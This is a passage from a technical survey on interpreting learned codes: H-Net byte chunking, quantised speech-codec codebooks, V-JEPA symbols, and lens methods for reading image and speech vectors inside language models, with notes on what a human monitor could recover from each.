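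More recent work has not clearly removed this doubt. *ISAC* (2025), which presents another filterbank design, cites earlier findings that learned filters do better when their starting settings are based on human hearing, although equal spacing did best on both of Anderson and colleagues' tasks. Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues (2025), in *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?*, accept that LEAF's filters barely learn. They instead fix each filter's centre frequency and let a small neural network adjust its sharpness in every frame, using the front end's output for the previous frame. Sharpness is the centre frequency divided by the bandwidth, so a filter at 3,000 Hz is 2,000 Hz wide at a sharpness of 1.5 and 1,200 Hz wide at 2.5.

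Zhang and colleagues report that this front end outperformed earlier learnable ones on speech, music and sound events. It is also harder to inspect, because a neural network sets the bandwidth and an inspector would have to log it frame by frame. The bandwidth at any moment still has a plain meaning.

### Learned boundaries in text

H-Net is a language model whose encoder learns where to divide text. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) presents it as a replacement for the tokeniser, the fixed procedure that splits text into words and word fragments before a language model processes it. H-Net receives raw bytes, which for English are single letters, spaces and punctuation marks. A small encoder turns each byte into a vector, and a router divides the sequence into chunks. A large main network processes one vector per chunk, and a small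 output network then predicts the next byte. The main and output networks together act as the decoder.

Write x̂ₜ for the encoder's vector at byte t. The router multiplies it by one learned matrix to get qₜ, and multiplies the previous byte's vector by another to get kₜ₋₁. The boundary probability is

pₜ = ½ · (1 − cos(qₜ, kₜ₋₁))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The router places a boundary wherever pₜ is at least 0.5, which means wherever the cosine is zero or negative. A cosine of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.1 and no boundary, while −0.2 gives 0.6 and a boundary. The first byte always counts as one.

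A yes-or-no decision passes no gradient, so H-Net also uses the probability itself. At a boundary with probability 0.6, the output network receives 0.6 times the new chunk's result plus 0.4 times the running result from earlier chunks. Errors in predicting the next byte can then adjust the router and the encoder. A second loss controls how many boundaries there are:

L = N/(N − 1) · ((N − 1)FG + (1 − F)(1 − G))

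F is the fraction of bytes marked as boundaries, G is the average boundary probability and N is the target number of bytes per chunk. For N = 6, the loss is 1 when F and G are both one sixth, 6 when every byte has a boundary probability of 1, and 1.2 when every byte has a boundary probability of 0. Neither loss requires boundaries to fall between words.

The one-stage model, which has a single router, placed most boundaries at spaces, much like SpaceByte, an earlier model with a hand-written rule for splitting at spaces and similar characters. When Hwang and colleagues removed some spaces from their example passage, the model often still divided the text between words. The two-stage model applies a second router to the chunks from the first. Its first stage placed boundaries at spaces and the first few letters of words, and its second stage formed larger units, including "the backbone", "such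 as" and the numbering "(ii)".

Unlike the filters in LEAF, these boundaries did not start out resembling the final result. The design did favour them, since it places boundaries where neighbouring vectors differ. When the researchers replaced that comparison with a prediction from each byte alone, the boundaries were less interpretable. The one-stage model also gained little over a fixed rule of splitting at spaces. In the smaller of two model sizes, it averaged 53.6% on seven language tasks, against 53.4% for the same architecture with the fixed rule, and in the larger size it did slightly worse than the fixed rule. The two-stage model did better than both, with 55.5% in the smaller size.

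In *H-NET++*, Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025) measured how often learned boundaries match real units of language, which pictures of a short passage cannot show. They used 2,000 Persian sentences with hand-marked boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. On a score that combines missed and false boundaries, their H-Net baseline reached 68.4%, their extended model 73.8%, and fixed-length chunks 31.2%. The extended model's loss includes a term that pulls boundaries towards those of a rule-based analyser, although they describe its agreement with the hand-marked boundaries as arising without explicit supervision. The baseline's score is therefore the better guide to how well boundaries learned from next-byte prediction alone match morphemes.

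Boundaries can also vary between training runs. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2026) kept H-Net's router rule but changed the target chunk length, N, during training. N stayed at 5.0 for the first 60% of training and then rose towards 6.5, with a further 5% increase whenever the recent loss was low enough. In the paper's example sentence, a 1.3-billion-parameter H-Net with N fixed at 6 split "checking" into "ch" and "ecking" and cut "model" into three pieces, while the adaptive version kept both words whole.

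Chunks averaged 4.35 and 4.37 bytes in the two models, so longer chunks do not explain the difference. Average accuracy rose only from 51.1% to 51.7%. Dang and colleagues tested only one-stage models and showed the boundaries in a single example, but the fixed-target result is a reason not to assume that every H-Net will divide text at spaces.

### The vector behind each boundary

The main network runs once for each boundary, so the boundaries show where it runs but not what information it receives. H-Net passes the main network the encoder's vector at the boundary byte and discards the vectors at the other bytes in the chunk. The encoder processes text from left to right, so that vector can contain information about any earlier byte. For example, a vector at the space after "new" may describe the whole word, part of it, or something from the previous sentence.

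An experiment by Hwang and colleagues supports this. When they replaced the selected vector with an average, a maximum or a learned combination of all the vectors in the chunk, performance stayed about the same. They concluded that the encoder learns to put the necessary context into the boundary vectors. The output network also receives a transformed copy of every byte's vector by a path that bypasses the main network, so even a full reading of the chunk vectors would miss part of the code.

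The rotation argument applies here too. Two H-Nets could divide a text identically and still have completely different codes if the router and the later networks had matching changes. Reading the vectors requires the methods used for continuous codes inside language models.

Hwang and colleagues built one version whose vectors can be compared with known ones. They took the main network from Llama 3.2 3B, an existing language model, and froze it. They used extra losses to train the router to mark the start of each Llama token and to train the vectors entering the main network to match Llama's token vectors, which closely resembles training an encoder on labelled concepts. The router's boundary decisions were more than 99.5% accurate.

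H-Net could not match Llama's tokeniser exactly, because the tokeniser uses letters that H-Net has not yet received. For example, the tokeniser splits "distill" into "dist" and "ill" but keeps "distinct" whole, although both words begin with "disti". Giving the vector-matching loss too much weight made the model worse at predicting text. The finished model scored 51.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 56.1% for the original Llama.

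## Reading quantised codes

A reader can count H-Net's boundaries, but the vectors associated with them are continuous. With a quantised code, a reader can collect every input that produced a given index. Whether those inputs have anything in common that a reader could name depends on how training fills the codebook.

### From a vector to an index

Let the codebook contain the vectors e₁, …, e_K. For an encoder output z, the quantiser finds the index k that minimises the distance ‖z − eₖ‖ and passes eₖ to the decoder. Suppose the codebook has two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and z is (0.9, 0.4). The distances are √(0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41 and √(0.9² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.08, so the quantiser picks (1, 0).

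Like H-Net's yes-or-no boundary decisions, this choice passes no gradient back to the encoder, because a small change in z almost never changes the nearest entry. The usual solution is the straight-through gradient, which Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, writes as

z_q = z + sg(eₖ − z)

where sg is a stop-gradient. On the way forward, the two copies of z cancel and the decoder receives eₖ. On the way back, the bracket counts as a constant, so the correction for z_q passes to z unchanged. If the decoder's error would fall with a larger second number, the encoder gets a correction that raises its own second number from 0.4, although the decoder actually received 0. The correction is an approximation, and it is more accurate the closer z lies to the chosen entry.

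Two further losses keep them close:

- The codebook loss, ‖sg(z) − eₖ‖², moves the entry towards the encoder's output.
- The commitment loss, β‖z − sg(eₖ)‖², moves the encoder's output towards the entry.

In the example, the squared distance is 0.17, so with the standard β of 0.25 the commitment loss is 0.0425. One gradient step of size 0.1 on the codebook loss moves the entry from (1, 0) to (0.98, 0.08). Many systems, including Liu's, drop the codebook loss and set each entry to a running average of the vectors assigned to it. An entry that is never the nearest to any vector doesn't move, so Liu also replaced neglected entries every 200 steps.

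A codebook entry ends up near the average of the encoder outputs assigned to it, but those outputs don't have to come from similar-sounding speech or similar-looking images.

### Indices that depend on other indices

A single codebook often captures too little detail for good sound. Residual quantisation adds further codebooks, each of which encodes what the earlier ones missed. Suppose the closest entry to the vector (0.9, 0.4) in the first codebook is (1, 0), which leaves a remainder of (−0.1, 0.4). If the second codebook contains (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), the closest entry to the remainder is (0, 0.5). The decoder receives the sum, (1, 0.5), and the error shrinks from 0.41 to 0.14.

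The second index can only be interpreted together with the first. The first codebook maps the vector (0.1, 1.4) to (0, 1), leaving a residual of (0.1, 0.4), which the second codebook again maps to (0, 0.5). If the second coordinate were loudness, the same second index would occur with a loudness of 0.5 in the earlier example and 1.5 in this one. Two nearly equal vectors can also differ in both indices. For example, (0.6, 0.5) becomes (1, 0) plus (0, 0.5), while (0.5, 0.6) becomes (0, 1) plus (0.5, 0).

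Mimi, the speech codec in the spoken dialogue system Moshi, shows the scale of the problem. In its usual configuration it produces 12.5 frames per second and describes each frame with eight indices, each pointing to one of 2,048 entries. An index therefore takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and the bit rate is

12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits per second

The uncompressed audio, at 24,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample, needs 384,000 bits per second. A monitor could store every index from a full day of speech in about 12 megabytes. But a single frame has 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, possible combinations of indices, far too many to catalogue or to check one by one in a proof.

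BigCodec avoids the dependence by using a single codebook. It produces 80 indices per second at 1,040 bits per second, so each index takes 13 bits and the codebook has 8,192 entries. A person could in principle compile a dictionary of these entries, though it would be long.

### Giving an index a meaning

To find out what an index stands for, researchers run labelled recordings through the encoder and count how often the index coincides with each phone (a single speech sound), speaker or pitch. A common summary is phone-normalised mutual information, or PNMI:

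PNMI = I(index; phone) / H(phone)

H(phone) is the uncertainty about the phone before one sees the index. With 16 equally likely phones, it is 4 bits. If seeing the index leaves 1 bit, the index removes 3 of the 4 bits, so PNMI is 3/4. Counting how often each index occurs with each phone shows only how the index relates to the input. To learn how an index affects the output, researchers decode it without the other indices, or swap it for another and measure how the output changes.

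Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025), in *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, applied these methods to four codecs with very different designs. They ran a test set of read audiobooks through the codecs and through HuBERT, a separately trained speech model. They had grouped HuBERT's features into 100 units that roughly correspond to phones. For each codec index, they counted the HuBERT units that occurred at the same time.

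For an average BigCodec index, the most common unit accounted for only 8% of occurrences. SpeechTokenizer's first codebook matched the units much better, as expected, because its developers added a loss that pulls this codebook towards HuBERT's features, a method called teacher distillation. DAC has no such teacher, but its most consistent links were also in the first codebook.

Sadok and colleagues looked for speaker identity by averaging the code vectors in each of 720 recordings by 24 speakers and plotting the averages in two dimensions. Recordings by the same speaker barely clustered in SpeechTokenizer's first codebook, clustered clearly in the fourth, and clustered more loosely in the eighth. To look for pitch, they took the indices that coincided with one vowel unit and coloured each by its mean pitch. They saw almost no order, and pitch varied by about 40 Hz around each mean. An estimate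 of mutual information peaked at the same codebooks as the visible clusters, but the estimator gives an upper bound, so a high value does not prove that the information is there.

Context made the indices much easier to read. Sadok and colleagues trained a transformer, AnCoGen, to predict content, pitch, loudness and speaker from a whole sequence of indices. It identified the correct HuBERT unit 73.6% of the time from BigCodec and 82.0% from SpeechTokenizer, compared with 81.2% from a mel spectrogram. Its average pitch error was 53% larger with BigCodec and 41% larger with SpeechTokenizer than with the spectrogram. BigCodec's indices therefore contain most of the phonetic content, even though a single index predicts it poorly. However, a person reading the indices this way gets predictions from another network, which also needs checking, and still has no list of what each index means.

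AnCoGen can also run in reverse. Sadok and colleagues replaced the description of the speaker, generated new indices and passed them to the codec's frozen decoder. The cosine similarity between the resulting voice and the target voice, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.68 for BigCodec and 0.74 for SpeechTokenizer. The decoder responds to speaker information in the indices, but this procedure rewrites all of them, so it cannot show which ones carry that information.

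### A dictionary that fails in the next sentence

Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, tested Mimi on two sentences that every speaker in the TIMIT speech corpus reads aloud. For each sentence they kept only the speakers whose recordings had the most common length, which left 58 for one and 55 for the other. In the first codebook, an index's most common phone accounted for about 89% of its occurrences on average. PNMI was 0.84 for both sentences, against 0.22 and 0.29 when the researchers shuffled the indices. The match from phones to indices was looser, with each phone spread over roughly six indices.

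From these scores, the dictionary looks nearly complete, but every speaker read the same words, so each phone always had the same neighbours. Saloev and colleagues therefore compared the indices for each phone between the two sentences. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which in their units is 0.693 when two distributions do not overlap. It averaged 0.61 over the 15 phones that occur in both sentences, compared with 0.14 for random splits of the same data. It was 0.693 for "s" and three other phones, so practically none of the indices that occurred with "s" in the first sentence occurred with it in the second.

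One likely reason is that each Mimi index covers 80 milliseconds, about as long as the average phone in the two sentences (82 and 74 milliseconds), so many indices cover parts of several phones. Saloev and colleagues conclude that the first codebook encodes variants of a phone that depend on its context. A usable dictionary would need examples of each phone in many contexts, and two sentences are far too few to estimate its size.

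They also report PNMI values of 0.56 to 0.67 for the other seven codebooks, which they take as evidence that phonetic information is spread through all eight. This is weak evidence because they ran the shuffled comparison only for the first codebook. An index that occurs once is perfectly associated with whatever phone it accompanied, so scarce data raise the score. The first sentence supplied 58 × 42 = 2,436 indices per codebook. By a rough calculation, that many indices spread evenly and at random over 2,048 entries would score about 0.8.

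A swapping test gives better evidence. Saloev and colleagues replaced every index in the first codebook with the same value and had a speech recogniser transcribe the result. The word error rate was 0.70, compared with 0.49 for an unaltered Mimi copy and 0.19 for the original recordings. The recogniser still got about 30% of the words right, or slightly more, so the later codebooks must carry some content. Replacing a single index made no difference. The test covered only eight sentences by one speaker.

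### Do early codebooks carry content and later ones voice?

People who work with codecs often assume that the first codebook encodes what someone said and the later ones encode how they sounded. In *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) trace this assumption to codecs that use teacher distillation. They also describe an older account in which the early codebooks instead capture coarse properties, including the speaker's identity, and the later ones add acoustic detail.

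Lee and colleagues tested 17 codecs by decoding speech from the first codebook alone, then from the first two, and so on. Automatic classifiers judged each version for seven traits, and the researchers measured how well these judgements agreed with those on the original recording, using Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement. They defined a trait's depth as the smallest value of

(k − 1)/(K − 1) for which κ(k) ≥ 0.9 · κ(K)

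where k is the number of codebooks used and K the total. Suppose a codec has eight codebooks and κ is 0.80 with all of them. The threshold is then 0.72, and if three codebooks are enough to reach it, the depth is 2/7, or about 0.29.

Averaged over the codecs, the speaker's sex had the smallest depth, followed by speech flow (fluency and kinds of stuttering). Accent, emotion and non-verbal sounds fell in between, and age group and voice quality, such as huskiness, had the greatest depth. Depth also varied within a trait. Laughter needed about 20% of the relative depth, while sneezes and coughs needed 50–60%. Irish and South African accents had greater depth than more widely represented ones, perhaps because they occur rarely in the codecs' training data.

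Teacher distillation did not remove the voice from the first codebook. On average, codecs with a teacher preserved more of most traits in the first codebook than codecs without one, although they needed a greater share of their codebooks to reach 90% of full agreement. The two groups differ in other ways, including the number of codebooks, so the teacher may not be the cause of these differences.

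Some of these results may reflect the classifiers rather than the codes. A classifier might still assign the same sex to a speaker because the pitch was preserved, even if a person would hear a different voice. Depth is also measured relative to each codec's own best score, so a codec that preserves a trait badly can still reach its threshold early. The emotion test used only 600 clips from 10 speakers.

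Together, the studies support half of the common claim about codecs trained with a teacher. In SpeechTokenizer and Mimi, phonetic information is clearest in the first codebook, but the later ones still carry some content, and every codebook carries information about the speaker. Discarding the later codebooks to anonymise speech may leave the speaker's sex recognisable, and a monitor that reads only the first may miss age or a cough.

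Papers often call the first codebook of such codecs "semantic". Mousavi and colleagues point out that "phonetic" would be more accurate, because these tokens usually represent speech sounds and not what the words mean.

### Symbols from a video model

A reader can also attach a codebook to an encoder that has none. Liu did this with V-JEPA 2, a video encoder that learns by predicting the vectors of hidden parts of a video and has no decoder that produces pictures. Liu froze the encoder and trained an eight-entry quantiser on its output. The quantiser turned each of a video's 1,568 patch vectors into one of eight symbols, and Liu used the most frequent symbol to represent the whole video.

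Liu used 48 videos of five actions, with at most ten per action, and compared three pairs of actions. Archery and bowling differ in grip, kite flying and high jumping in the shape of the main object, and marching and archery in the timing of the movement. If the code reflects these physical conditions, the symbol frequencies should differ between the two actions in each pair.

Symbol 5 was the most common for all five actions. Nearly all the archery videos and about 90% of the bowling videos got symbol 5, and the rest of the bowling videos got symbol 4. The marching videos were split roughly 70%, 20% and 10% over three symbols. Liu reports p-values of about 0.0001 for the first two pairs and below 10⁻¹⁰ for the third.

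Those p-values are much too small because the tests treated patches from one video as independent observations. Liu acknowledges this, and that the effective sample size is closer to the number of videos. With about ten videos per action, a shift of 10% is one video. An exact test gives p = 1 for ten out of ten against nine out of ten, and about 0.21 for ten out of ten against seven out of ten, as for archery and marching. The analysis also went through several versions, and an earlier one that averaged the patches in each time step found no significant difference for grip (p = 0.357).

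Even a reliable difference would not isolate grip or timing, because archery and bowling videos also differ in background. Archery usually takes place outdoors, while bowling takes place in a bowling lane. Liu accepts this and leaves controlled footage to later work.

Liu argues more broadly that discrete symbols make a code auditable, because a statistical test can refute the claim that two clips are similar when both map to symbol 5. This is correct and useful for counts. A monitor could record normal symbol frequencies and raise an alarm when they shift, even if nobody knows what the symbols mean. Statisticians can also compare sets of continuous vectors, but tests on counts are simpler and the records are smaller.

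A shift in frequencies does not explain its cause. Liu agrees that an index has no intrinsic meaning, and that someone has to establish its meaning by finding which conditions consistently produce it. This takes the same labelled counts and swaps as for speech codecs, and the Mimi results show that a meaning found in one context may not hold in another. Frequencies also ignore order, so two videos with the same symbols in a different order would have the same frequencies.

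Another limitation of Liu's symbols is that they reduce each patch from 1,024 numbers to 3 bits, while any network attached to V-JEPA 2 would still receive all 1,024. Normal symbol counts therefore cannot rule out an important change in the rest of the code. A codec's decoder, by contrast, receives only the codebook entries, so a complete record of the indices contains everything the decoder received.

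### When the downstream model also trains the codebook

Developers usually train a codebook for reconstruction and freeze it before another model learns to use it, so a dictionary of what each entry represents stays valid. If training the other model also updates the encoder and codebook, index 417 may represent different image patches from one week of training to the next.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Vision Tokenizer Tuning*, trained an image tokeniser in this way. A tokeniser here is an encoder with a quantiser, and theirs had 131,072 codebook entries. Many earlier systems gave the language model only the index numbers, through which no gradient can pass. Wang and colleagues instead passed the codebook vectors through a connector to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained everything with the loss

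L = L_caption + α · L_reconstruction

With α = 0.25, the score on SEED-Bench, a set of questions about images, rose from 54.8 to 60.0. The score on TextVQA, which asks about text in images, rose from 40.9 to 46.9. Reconstruction became slightly worse. The rFID, which measures how much the statistics of reconstructed images differ from those of real ones, rose from 1.03 to 1.65.

Training the tokeniser on captions alone raised the two scores slightly further, to 61.2 and 48.0, but rFID jumped to 45.70. The caption loss does not pass through the image decoder, so the decoder could not adapt as the code changed. The jump therefore shows that the code had moved away from the format the decoder had learned, but not how much visual detail the code had lost. A monitor that used the old decoder to display the code's contents would have shown much worse pictures.

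Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer*, found a more serious failure in an image generator called EOSTok. The encoder in its tokeniser turns an image into a sequence of indices, and a second network learns to predict each index from the ones before it. They trained the two together, so the loss for predicting the next index also changed the encoder. That loss falls if the second network predicts better or if the encoder produces more predictable indices. An encoder that gave every image the same sequence of indices would make prediction perfect, but the indices would carry no information about the image.

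| Training | Codebook entries in use | Correct next-index predictions | rFID | Error in generated images (gFID) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.8% | 11.8% | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| Joint, with reconstruction and next-index losses | 51.8% | 30.2% | 4.92 | 8.01 |
| Joint, with an added loss on decoded predictions | 99.7% | 11.9% | 1.02 | 3.32 |

In the second row, the code collapsed onto about half of its entries despite the reconstruction loss. Chu and colleagues solved this by decoding the second network's predictions into an image and penalising the difference from the original, so predictable indices helped only if they also produced the right image.

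The collapse matters for Yang's idea of training codecs partly for a second model. A loss that rewards predictability can favour a code that another network models easily because it contains less information. Such a code has fewer symbols for a person to learn, but each one covers a wider variety of images.

Neither team measured how joint training affected readability. Wang and colleagues report scores on visual tasks and the quality of reconstruction and generation. Chu and colleagues report image quality, prediction accuracy and codebook use, and plot how the codebook vectors are arranged, but do not examine what individual entries represent. The counting methods used for speech would also work here. Researchers could collect the image regions that produce each index before and after joint training, measure how strongly each index is associated with labelled objects, colours and textures,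 and use a shuffled baseline to correct for rare indices. They would also need to test the old dictionary on the new code, because an entry's meaning can change even if the entry remains equally easy to name.

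## Reading continuous codes inside language models

A continuous vector almost never occurs twice, so researchers cannot build a dictionary by collecting the inputs that share one. But a language model already contains vectors for many known words, so they can take the vector for part of an image or recording and report the words whose vectors are closest to it. Unlike a probe, this method needs no labels or training.

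### Three comparisons for one patch

One patch of the church tower photograph shows a clock. The connector turns the encoder's vector for this patch into a vector p, which enters the language model at layer 0, and each later layer adds an update to it. The vector at the patch's position after the layer the researcher wants to inspect is h.

The simplest comparison uses the input embedding table, which has one vector eⱼ for each word or word fragment j in the model's vocabulary. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, call this method EmbedLens. It computes the cosine similarity

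score(j) = h · eⱼ / (‖h‖ ‖eⱼ‖)

and returns the words with the highest scores, usually five. It assumes that the connector places an image vector near the vectors of words that describe the image.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses the table at the other end of the model. After its last layer, a language model normalises h and multiplies it by an output matrix W, which has one row per vocabulary item, to get the probability of each possible next word. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer:

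probabilities = softmax(W · norm(h))

Softmax turns scores into probabilities. The method assumes that h is already in the last layer's format. Because the model learned W to predict the next word, the result may be a word that would come next rather than one that describes the patch.

LatentLens, the method of Krojer and colleagues, compares h with words in context. They run a large collection of phrases through the language model and store the vector r for each word at several layers. The score is again a cosine,

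score(r) = h · r / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

but each result comes with the phrase the word appeared in. The stored vector may come from a different layer than h. The method assumes that h resembles the model's internal state for some word in some stored phrase.

The three methods can return different words for the same vector, as in this invented example. Suppose h is (3, 4). In the input table, "stone" is (0, 1) and "gold" is (1, 0), so their cosines with h are 0.8 and 0.6, and EmbedLens returns "stone". In the output matrix, "stone" is still (0, 1) but "gold" is (2, 0). Their dot products with h are 4 and 6, and normalising h scales both equally, so the logit lens returns "gold". LatentLens has a stored vector (0.5, 0.9) for "clocks" in the phrase "stone tower with gold clocks", whose cosine with h is 0.99, so it returns "clocks".

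In real models, the input table has a single entry for "stories", whether the word means floors of a building or tales, while LatentLens has a separate vector for each use. The logit lens's bias towards the next word also appears with images of printed text. Krojer and colleagues found that on a patch where LatentLens returned "couch", the logit lens returned "potato".

### How many image vectors have a fitting word

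Krojer and colleagues built nine models by pairing each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B) with each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the connectors, on long captions. For LatentLens, they ran about 3 million short descriptions of image regions through each language model and stored vectors from eight layers.

They then sampled 100 patches from 100 images and read each patch's vector at nine layers. GPT-5 received the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, along with the five best words from one method. It judged whether each word named something visible in the box, expressed a related idea, or named something elsewhere in the image. A vector counted as readable if at least one word fit any of these categories. GPT-5's judgements matched the researchers' in 84.4% of 1,020 cases.

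This test is lenient, since a vector for a patch of sky can pass if one of its five words names the tower beside it. About one in six fitting words described something outside the box. A connector trained for only 100 steps scored 11.7%, which gives a rough idea of how often words pass by accident.

Across all the layers tested in these nine models and six released ones, an average of 68% of vectors were readable with LatentLens, 32% with the nearest word in the input table, and 24% with the logit lens. The logit lens depended heavily on depth, giving fitting words for fewer than 25% of vectors in the lower layers of all nine models but for 60–80% at layers 24 and 30 of those built on OLMo. The share readable with the input table varied more with the language model. It was 34–62% in the OLMo models, 20–50% in the Llama models and under 20% in the Qwen2 models.

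For four of the pairs, the researchers also tried the tuned lens, a logit lens with a small trained correction for each layer. The table gives the percentage of readable vectors, averaged over layers:

| Encoder and language model | LatentLens | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with Llama 3 8B | 77.4 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| SigLIP with Qwen2-7B | 74.3 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| SigLIP with Llama 3 8B | 62.3 | 8.9 | 7.1 |
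| CLIP with OLMo-7B | 72.3 | 25.2 | 34.3 |

Someone using only the logit lens would conclude that the codes in the first three rows were almost unreadable. The readable share is also a poor predictor of how well a model works. The Llama model with DINOv2 has the highest share in the table, yet captions from the DINOv2 models had an average quality score of 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for captions from the models with CLIP or SigLIP.

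The individual words are less stable than the percentages. When Krojer and colleagues retrained the connector between OLMo and CLIP from a different random start, the readable share changed by only 0.4 percentage points, but on average 2.5 of the top five words stayed the same. Many of the new words had similar meanings. A monitor that checks for one exact word could therefore miss the same content after the connector is retrained, even if the encoder and language model have not changed.

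LatentLens needs little enough compute and memory for a monitor to run it on every image. With the stored vectors in memory, the search takes about 29 milliseconds per image. In a test on three of the models, keeping only 1% of the vectors lowered the readable share from 71.6% to 67.3%.

### Image vectors that hardly depend on the image

Fan and colleagues used a much stricter test. They took photographs in which people had drawn boxes around objects and labelled them, and checked whether the label was among the five nearest words for each patch inside the box. At the language model's input, the label was among those five words for only about 2% of the patches. This share rose over the early layers and settled at about 10% after the seventh layer.

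Much of the gap between these figures and Krojer and colleagues' must come from the scoring, since both teams compared vectors with the same kind of table. A patch on a dog's ear whose nearest word is "fur" fails the label test but would pass with GPT-5 as the judge. A patch in the corner of the box may show only grass, so the correct word for it would also fail the label test. A percentage of readable vectors therefore means little unless the reader knows what counted as a correct reading.

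Fan and colleagues also looked for image vectors that repeat. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5, a model that combines a frozen CLIP encoder with a connector and a language model that its developers tuned together. Within each image, they grouped vectors whose cosine similarity was at least 0.9, and then compared the groups across images. They divided the vectors into three kinds:

- Sink vectors are nearly identical in every image. One set has abnormally large values in CLIP's last layer, and its nearest word in the input table is the fragment "igh". Another set, whose nearest word is "jav", draws a large share of the language model's attention from the third layer or so onwards.
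- Dead vectors make up about 30% of the total. They also barely change between images, but they attract little attention. Their nearest words are mostly punctuation and pieces of words.
- Alive vectors, about 60% of the total, differ between images and lie closer to the word vectors. They contain the information about objects, colours and printed text.

Removing the sink or dead vectors did not lower LLaVA's average score on a set of benchmarks, which suggests that they contribute little. But they produce false readings for a person inspecting the code, because EmbedLens returns the nearest word to any vector. It returns "igh" for a sink vector just as it returns "clock" for a useful one.

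These groups may be peculiar to older encoders. Fan and colleagues found no such repetition and much more variety among the vectors in the more recent models Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL.

### Meaning from the encoder and meaning from the language model

A word read at layer 0 describes the encoder's code after the connector has translated it. A connector that processes each vector separately cannot add information about the image, because that vector is its only input. If we can tell from p that a patch shows a clock, the encoder's output already contained that information, even if that output didn't resemble any word vector.

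Krojer and colleagues traced how this translation develops by saving the connector between CLIP and OLMo at several points in training and applying LatentLens to each version. After 100 steps, 13% of vectors in layers 0 and 1 were readable. After 1,000 steps, 67% were readable in those layers but only 17% in the deeper layers. By 6,000 steps, about 75% were readable at all depths. The encoder produced exactly the same vectors throughout, so training had made the information it had already extracted from the image more readable.

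In the nine models with frozen language models, the later layers added little to these vectors. The cosine similarity between an image vector and its own starting value often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while for a text vector it often fell below 0.4 by the fourth layer. One cause is that image vectors in these models are often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors, so a layer's update turns them less. An update of length 1 at right angles to a vector turns it by 45 degrees if the vector has length 1, but by only about half a degree if it has length 100. When Fan and colleagues shrank LLaVA's image vectors to a hundredth of their length, the layers changed them much more, and the model did worse at image understanding.

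Krojer and colleagues also found that image vectors at layer 0 usually resemble text vectors from the middle of the language model, around layer 8 or 16, rather than those from its first layers. By those middle layers, the model has combined each word with its context. This helps explain why LatentLens succeeds on vectors that match nothing in the input table.

The language model changes image vectors more when developers train it on images too. Qwen2-VL, an earlier relative of Qwen3-VL, had all its parts unfrozen at some stages of training, and the similarity between an image vector and its starting value fell from 0.96 in its early layers to 0.10 in its late ones. A reading from a late layer of such a model may reflect what the language model inferred from neighbouring patches. Reading at layer 0 is a safer way to check the encoder, but a model like Qwen3-VL adds further encoder features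 in its first three layers and needs a reading at each of them.

### Transcripts inside speech models

A reading is easier to score when the input is speech, because each recording has a transcript. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) looked for the transcript inside two released models, Ultravox and Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, on 1,000 recordings. Billa applied the logit lens at nine depths, took the most probable word at each position and measured the fraction of these words that appeared anywhere in the true transcript. Billa also trained linear probes to spell out the transcript one character at a time, and scored them by 1 minus the character error rate.

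| Layer | Ultravox, logit lens | Ultravox, probe | Qwen2-Audio, logit lens | Qwen2-Audio, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.012 | 0.07 | 0.013 | 0.51 |
| 24 | 0.149 | 0.11 | 0.135 | 0.43 |
| 31 | 0.342 | 0.20 | 0.218 | 0.29 |

At the input to Qwen2-Audio's language model, the logit lens recovers almost no text, while a probe recovers half of the characters. The text is therefore present, but in a form that the output matrix cannot decode. In Ultravox, both methods recover almost nothing at layer 0, and text becomes readable only as the language model processes the recording.

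Billa concludes that Ultravox's language model does much of the transcription itself. This is plausible, but the code must already contain the words, because the language model receives nothing else about the recording and still sorted spoken news items into four topics with 83.3% accuracy. Its layers must have turned that information into a form that the two methods could extract. The probe may also underestimate Ultravox, because this type of probe outputs at most one character per vector and would fail wherever a vector covers several characters.

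The logit lens columns for the two models can't be compared directly, because Billa read only the audio positions for Ultravox but all positions, including the written prompt, for Qwen2-Audio. The score also ignores word order and does not penalise missing words. For one recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", Ultravox's layer 31 gave "the House of Commons in July", which scores well despite the wrong date.

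Billa tested how much someone could learn from such fragments by giving the text from layer 31 to a separate copy of Ultravox's language model. The copy identified news topics correctly 88.1% of the time, slightly more often than Ultravox itself on the same items (86.7%). When judging whether film reviews were positive, it scored 51.3%, about chance, while Ultravox scored 84.2%. A few surviving keywords are enough to reveal a topic, but losing a word like "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. A monitor that read these layers could probably identify a conversation's topic, but not whether the speaker agreed to something or refused it.

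### Words that the speaker has not said yet

*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studies models that both receive and produce speech. A separately trained encoder turns the sound into a quantised code with 500 possible units, and the language model learns to predict the next unit or written word. Its training data include sentences in which some words are written and others spoken. None of the training requires the model to produce a transcript.

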